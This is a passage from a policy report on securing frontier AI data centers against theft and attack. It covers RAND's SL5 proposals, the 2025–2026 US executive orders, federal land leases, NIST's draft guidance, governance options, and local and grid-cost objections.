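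The draft therefore confines each weight enclave to one facility and requires staff to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest some forms of training might work with one delivery of drives a day, but call the idea speculative. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If no one can, SL5 would favor very large single sites over clusters that span several campuses.

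### Is it easier to protect a finished model?

Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one, because neither the weights nor the software has to change. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, presents an SL5 design for sites that only run trained models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

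RAND says that companies or governments could build such a site today with proven technologies. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible, but the new design has a much narrower job, with limited connections to the outside, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for ordinary commercial services. The next steps are a detailed design and a prototype, so the claim that existing technology is enough has not yet been tested in practice.

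A secure inference site also can't protect a model that someone stole during training. It would be most useful for a model that turned out dangerous only after its developer had finished it, provided nobody had already taken a copy. Nevo suggested using the pilot sites for such emergencies.

### Could any working system keep out a top state?

There are good reasons to doubt that isolation would protect a frontier data center from a hostile state. Running a model requires people to maintain the machines, suppliers to deliver parts and some way to send answers out. An attacker with $1 billion and several years can look for a weakness in each of these. Companies might also find real isolation too expensive and settle for something cheaper that they still call isolation.

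Supporters of SL5 can reply that RAND defines it as protection that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations, not as a guarantee. Even the most capable states can carry out only a handful of such operations. Some defenses also work after a break-in. If a limit on outgoing data makes a theft take several months instead of half an hour, the defenders have many more chances to catch it.

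That reply is persuasive about theft over a network, but weaker about an insider who carries out a drive or a supplier who tampers with the device that enforces the limit. The doubters are probably right that no company can promise to keep out a highly capable state for years. SL5 could still make theft slower, riskier and more expensive, which matters a lot when a model loses much of its value within a year or two. But it would be unwise to base policy on weights staying secret indefinitely.

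### Where do AI companies stand now?

Companies' security plans have fallen well short of these proposals. In 2025, Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2, which is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo also found no concrete security measures in OpenAI's commitments for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Since then, senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to the SL5 draft, but their involvement does not commit either company to adopting it.

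Two incidents in October 2026 give a limited view of actual security. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk.

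The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty.

Neither case tested how well the companies protect their weights against a state. The Anthropic intrusion suggests that a small team with AI agents can now do work that once took more people. RAND classifies attackers by staff and budget, so the same budget may buy a more dangerous attack than in 2024. The alleged recording at OpenAI is closer to the problem of protecting algorithmic insights, because a recorded executive meeting could reveal research plans but not several terabytes of weights.

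The lack of reported thefts is not very reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

### What if the attacker wants to destroy the site?

A state that can't steal a model may still be able to destroy the data center. On March 1, 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud data centers in the Gulf. According to Amazon's account in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), drones "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires.

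The strikes disrupted banking, payments and other services in the region. At the end of April, Amazon still expected the restoration of its UAE operations to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. It concludes that Iran very probably chose the UAE sites deliberately, though it is unlikely that Iran knew whether they did any military work. Iran may have wanted to scare off investment in the Gulf, disrupt daily life and send a message to companies that support the US military.

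Almost none of the measures that protect a model from theft, such as encryption, vetted staff and limits on outgoing data, would have stopped a drone. Chan (2026) pointed out in *Iran’s revenge* that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders. Large data centers are also hard to hide, and Epoch AI's public database shows how easily outsiders can locate the biggest AI sites. Normally only governments can provide air defenses, and a host country may have more urgent things to protect.

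The strikes strengthen the case for building in the United States. The UAE ranked alongside the United States at the top of the Carnegie Endowment's comparison of places to build, but it is within reach of Iranian drones. IAPS had already warned that sites outside the West would be especially vulnerable to attack. But RUSI cautions against hasty conclusions because the Gulf still has cheap energy and plenty of money to invest. American sites are farther from most hostile forces, though they could still be sabotaged.

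Amazon could advise its cloud customers to move their work to other regions, but the owner of a frontier cluster might have nowhere to move a training run that needs a gigawatt of power. Keeping checkpoints in another location would save the work done so far, but every extra copy is another target for thieves. Spreading the cluster over several sites would reduce the damage from any one strike, but it would require the fast connections between sites that the SL5 draft tries to avoid.

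## What have governments done, and who objects?

In January 2025, the US government offered developers federal land for AI data centers on condition that they protect their models. Six months later it withdrew that offer and made a new one without the condition.

### What did the first order ask for?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), six days before leaving office. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find, if possible, at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. A site of any size qualified if its owner could use it to train a model about as good as the best of its time. Developers were to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

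The order put its security conditions in the lease terms. Companies would have to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection for model weights. They would sign an agreement to work with the AI Safety Institute, then the government's main AI testing body, to evaluate their models for national security risks. They would also have to report their investors, limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk, and give the government access to their models for national security work at market rates or better.

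That resembles the bargain behind IFP's special compute zones, but the order didn't specify a security level or a class of attacker to defend against. It left NIST to choose from "available standards and guidelines", and IAPS later found that none of the existing standards were specific to AI data centers. A company might have met the terms with defenses that would stop criminals but not a hostile state. The departments could also leave out terms they thought conflicted with national defense or the public interest.

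IFP thought the order was a start but objected that it had no full plan for faster permits or for the shortage of gas turbines, allowed only clean energy, and set security requirements too weak to keep out hostile states. Under the energy rule, developers had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and a gas plant counted as clean only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted a replacement order that dropped the clean energy rules and set up special compute zones on federal land.

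### What did its replacement keep?

President Trump revoked the Biden order on July 23, 2025, with order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, as well as factories and power equipment that such sites depend on, including gas turbines. The 100-megawatt threshold is a fiftieth of the size IFP envisioned for a zone.

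It directs agencies to create new exclusions from environmental review and the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and other support. If federal money pays for less than half of a project, agencies are to presume that the money alone does not trigger an environmental review under NEPA. A developer could therefore borrow almost $5 billion from the government for a $10 billion project without the loan triggering a NEPA review, though the project might still need one for other reasons, such as using federal land.

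| Subject | Order 14141, January 2025 | Order 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Tenants must follow security standards that cover them | No requirement |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Investors | Disclosure, and limits on national security grounds | No requirement |
| Government use of models | Access at market rates or better | No requirement |
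| Military land | Same terms as other federal sites | Leases subject to "security and force protection considerations" |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment all eligible for help |

The Trump order at least partly addressed two of IFP's complaints by speeding up permits and accepting gas. It went backwards on the third, because IFP had wanted stricter security and the new order has no security standards for tenants. The condition on military leases is meant to protect the base and the people on it, and it doesn't mention the tenant's model. An agency can still write security terms into a particular lease, but the order gives it no reason to and no standard to use.

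The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) at the same time. In its section on permits, the plan promises to build quickly "while Guaranteeing Security", which here mainly means keeping out technology from foreign adversaries. Under the plan, the power and telecommunications equipment that supports AI should contain none of their hardware or software, and the computing equipment should be American. This would reduce the risk of a planted backdoor, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from bribing an employee or stealing a password.

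A separate section of the plan calls for new technical standards for military and intelligence data centers. These sites must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5, its highest security level. The administration therefore accepted the researchers' view of the threat, but applied it only to sites that handle government secrets. Spies could still steal model weights from the less protected commercial sites where companies train the models.

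The plan also calls for agencies to help AI developers guard against hackers and insiders. None of this is binding, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order favors voluntary measures and disclaims any power to require licenses for AI models.

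### What has happened on federal land?

The Energy Department began looking for sites before the Biden order was revoked. In April 2025, it listed 16 candidates and asked companies what they would need. In July, it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that the department might pick developers by the end of the year.

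The Department of Energy did not ask for proposals for three of the sites until September 2025, and had yet to do so for Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The Biden order's lease terms had ceased to apply two months earlier, so they never governed a competition for any of these sites.

| Site | Position in summer 2026 |
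|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum chosen in July to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield chosen in July for a $100 billion campus |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Similar project announced in March |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Department not accepting the proposals it had asked for |

The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River, fifteen months after the site appeared on the government's list. The data center would run on natural gas first and on advanced nuclear power later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*.

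Paducah is the bigger project. *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026) describes a campus that the investment firm Brookfield would develop and run, with its own gas plant and batteries. $100 billion would pay for roughly 3 GW at the cost per megawatt of xAI's Colossus 2, or somewhat less once the power plant is included. Paducah and Portsmouth are both former uranium enrichment plants that the government is still decontaminating, though Portsmouth wasn't among the original four sites.

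The Department of Energy promoted two possible sites in Oak Ridge in October 2025. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had shifted its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

*The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) reviewed the early record at energy sites and military bases in July 2026. It concluded that federal control of a site removes one bottleneck, but that developers still have to get through leasing, environmental review, power supply, grid connection, financing and construction. The dates support this conclusion, since under the Biden order construction was expected to begin by January 2026, but Savannah River had no developer until July. Meanwhile, Amazon built the largest AI site in the country at New Carlisle without a federal zone.

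So far there is little evidence that federal land saves developers time, which weakens the security bargain. But the government could still include security terms in the Savannah River lease, which it was negotiating in July 2026.

### What would NIST's guidance cover?

One part of the Action Plan has led to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's first draft on the subject, numbered SP 800-239. NIST published it on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. The draft starts from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which also link thousands of processors, and examines what is different about AI.

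It divides an AI data center into four zones:

- The computing zone holds the chips that train and run models.
- The data storage zone holds training data, models and saved copies.
- The access zone connects the site to the outside and handles requests from users.
- The management zone is where administrators configure the system and watch for attacks.

The access zone differs most from its supercomputer counterpart, because an AI service takes requests from many strangers. Some may try to copy the model through its answers or trick it into revealing private information. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording requests and answers so operators can spot suspicious patterns. For high-security sites, they mention limiting how fast data can pass through the gateways, which is also one of the main ideas in the SL5 draft.

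Attackers can also target the small management processor in each server, which lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. An attacker who controls this processor can work beneath the operating system and keep access even after a complete reinstallation. When several customers share a chip, one may find traces of another's data in the chip's memory. The draft also counts AI agents as possible insiders, since they can act on their own within the system. It warns that attackers could intercept traffic between data centers that train a model together, but makes no recommendation specific to that problem.

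The draft is narrower than its title suggests. It leaves out the site perimeter, the buildings, the systems that control power and cooling, and the security of suppliers and staff. NIST plans to cover these separately. The omitted areas include some of the most important defenses against attacks by a state, such as guarded rooms and staff vetting.

The draft also doesn't sort its recommendations by the attackers they would stop, so a government that wanted SL4 or SL5 in return for land couldn't simply tell a developer to follow it. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines, and it is voluntary for private companies. Still, it is a start on the standard that the Biden order lacked, and a future lease or law could make its successor compulsory.

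### How could a government make companies comply?

A standard needs someone to enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares four options for governing AI security. It draws on a study of seven American security regimes in fields like nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government and the AI industry.

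| Option | How it works | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes security compulsory for high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must qualify before agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry body audits and certifies members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
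| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and get advice and intelligence | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies, try to break into their systems and protect whistleblowers. It could fine companies or suspend their operations. Mitch and colleagues think this option is the most likely to produce defenses against hostile states. However, it would cost companies the most and require a new law.

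The second option would extend the program through which the government already approves cloud services. Outside assessors would check each developer, and agencies could withdraw approval from any that didn't meet the requirements. A company that didn't want federal customers could ignore the program, and more companies would do so if the requirements were too strict, which limits how much security the government can ask for.

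Special compute zones have the same weakness. Land may even be a weaker incentive than federal contracts, because a developer needs a site only once but may want government business for years.

The ratings are the RAND team's judgments, not measurements. The team does not recommend one option, saying that the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks AI could become. Compulsory standards are easier to justify if a stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe, while someone who expects ordinary commercial losses might be content with certification. Under the executive orders of 2025 and 2026, American policy is closest to the fourth option, which RAND rates lowest on security.

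A 2026 proposal would designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status the US government gives to sectors like energy and finance. The designation usually brings a lead federal agency and better ways to share warnings about attacks, but it doesn't create binding security rules by itself. Congress or a regulator would have to add them. The Action Plan already recommends a center for sharing information about AI threats, so the designation would add most if it led to inspections or minimum standards.

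### Do Britain and the European Union ask for more?

Britain has gone further in separating security from access to land. Its AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, offer help with planning permission and grid connections. The main entry conditions concern power and land, and applicants had to show they could get at least 500 megawatts by 2030. The government has addressed security separately, designating data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and introducing a cybersecurity bill in November 2025 that would make operators of larger data centers manage risks and report serious incidents.

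Those duties would also apply outside the zones, so a company could not escape them by building elsewhere. That avoids the main weakness of IFP's bargain. But they cover data centers in general, most of which don't hold frontier models, and fall well short of SL5.

The European Commission also proposed offering developers faster permits in exchange for meeting certain conditions. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, it planned a law to simplify permits for data centers that met requirements on resource efficiency and innovation. The Commission mainly wanted data centers to use energy and water efficiently. It dealt with security separately, through a plan to run certain highly critical services on secure European clouds.

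### What is the case against fast-tracking data centers?

Critics of the American policy mostly object that it gives private companies public land and money while taking decisions away from the people affected, not that its security is weak. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* that the administration is trying to override state and local authority and bypass Congress. The institute wants Congress to oversee all federal investment in data centers.

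The concern about local authority is well founded. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that officials want to use the land partly to overcome growing local opposition. IFP itself recommended federal land "where local control is limited". People living near such a site may have to put up with noise, traffic and gas fumes without the zoning vote they would have had on private land.

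Supporters can answer that AI infrastructure benefits the whole country but mostly bothers its neighbors, so the country may build too little if every county has a veto. Former uranium plants are also better places for heavy industry than most. That is a good argument for choosing sites like Paducah, but it doesn't justify denying residents a say in how a developer builds there. The Biden order tried to reduce the conflict by favoring sites near communities that wanted a data center.

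The administration has a stronger reply on Congress, because the July 2025 order relies on existing laws for leasing federal land and is subject to the money Congress has made available. But Congress passed those laws before anyone was planning $100 billion data centers, and it could reasonably want to set the terms itself.

The public also gets less in return than it would have under the first order. Biden's leases would have required developers to pay fair market value for the land, cover the government's costs and plan to offer spare computing power to small firms. The replacement order does not list these requirements, although the law on military leases separately requires fair rent. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah but only 600 permanent ones, or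 about $167 million of investment for each permanent job. Supporters would point to tax revenue, new power plants and a use for contaminated land. Most of the investment is also private money that the county would not otherwise receive.

Electricity bills affect far more people. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to ensure enough power plants are available. In 2025 its independent market monitor estimated that data centers, including ones not yet built, had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's auction. Households pay part of that. However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in the same year that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the cost of the grid over more sales.

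Both findings can be right, because new customers lower everyone's costs when the grid has spare capacity and raise them when it is short of power plants. In much of the country, AI developers now face something closer to a shortage. Supporters reply that data centers should bring their own power, as Brookfield plans to do in Kentucky, and federal regulators have moved in that direction. Bringing their own power protects households from much of the cost, but a site with its own gas plant still competes with utilities for gas and turbines.

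Local resistance has already slowed construction. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this resistance, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these were delays, and developers may have moved some of the blocked projects elsewhere. But if building on private land becomes harder, federal sites will be worth more to developers, and the government could demand more security in exchange for them.
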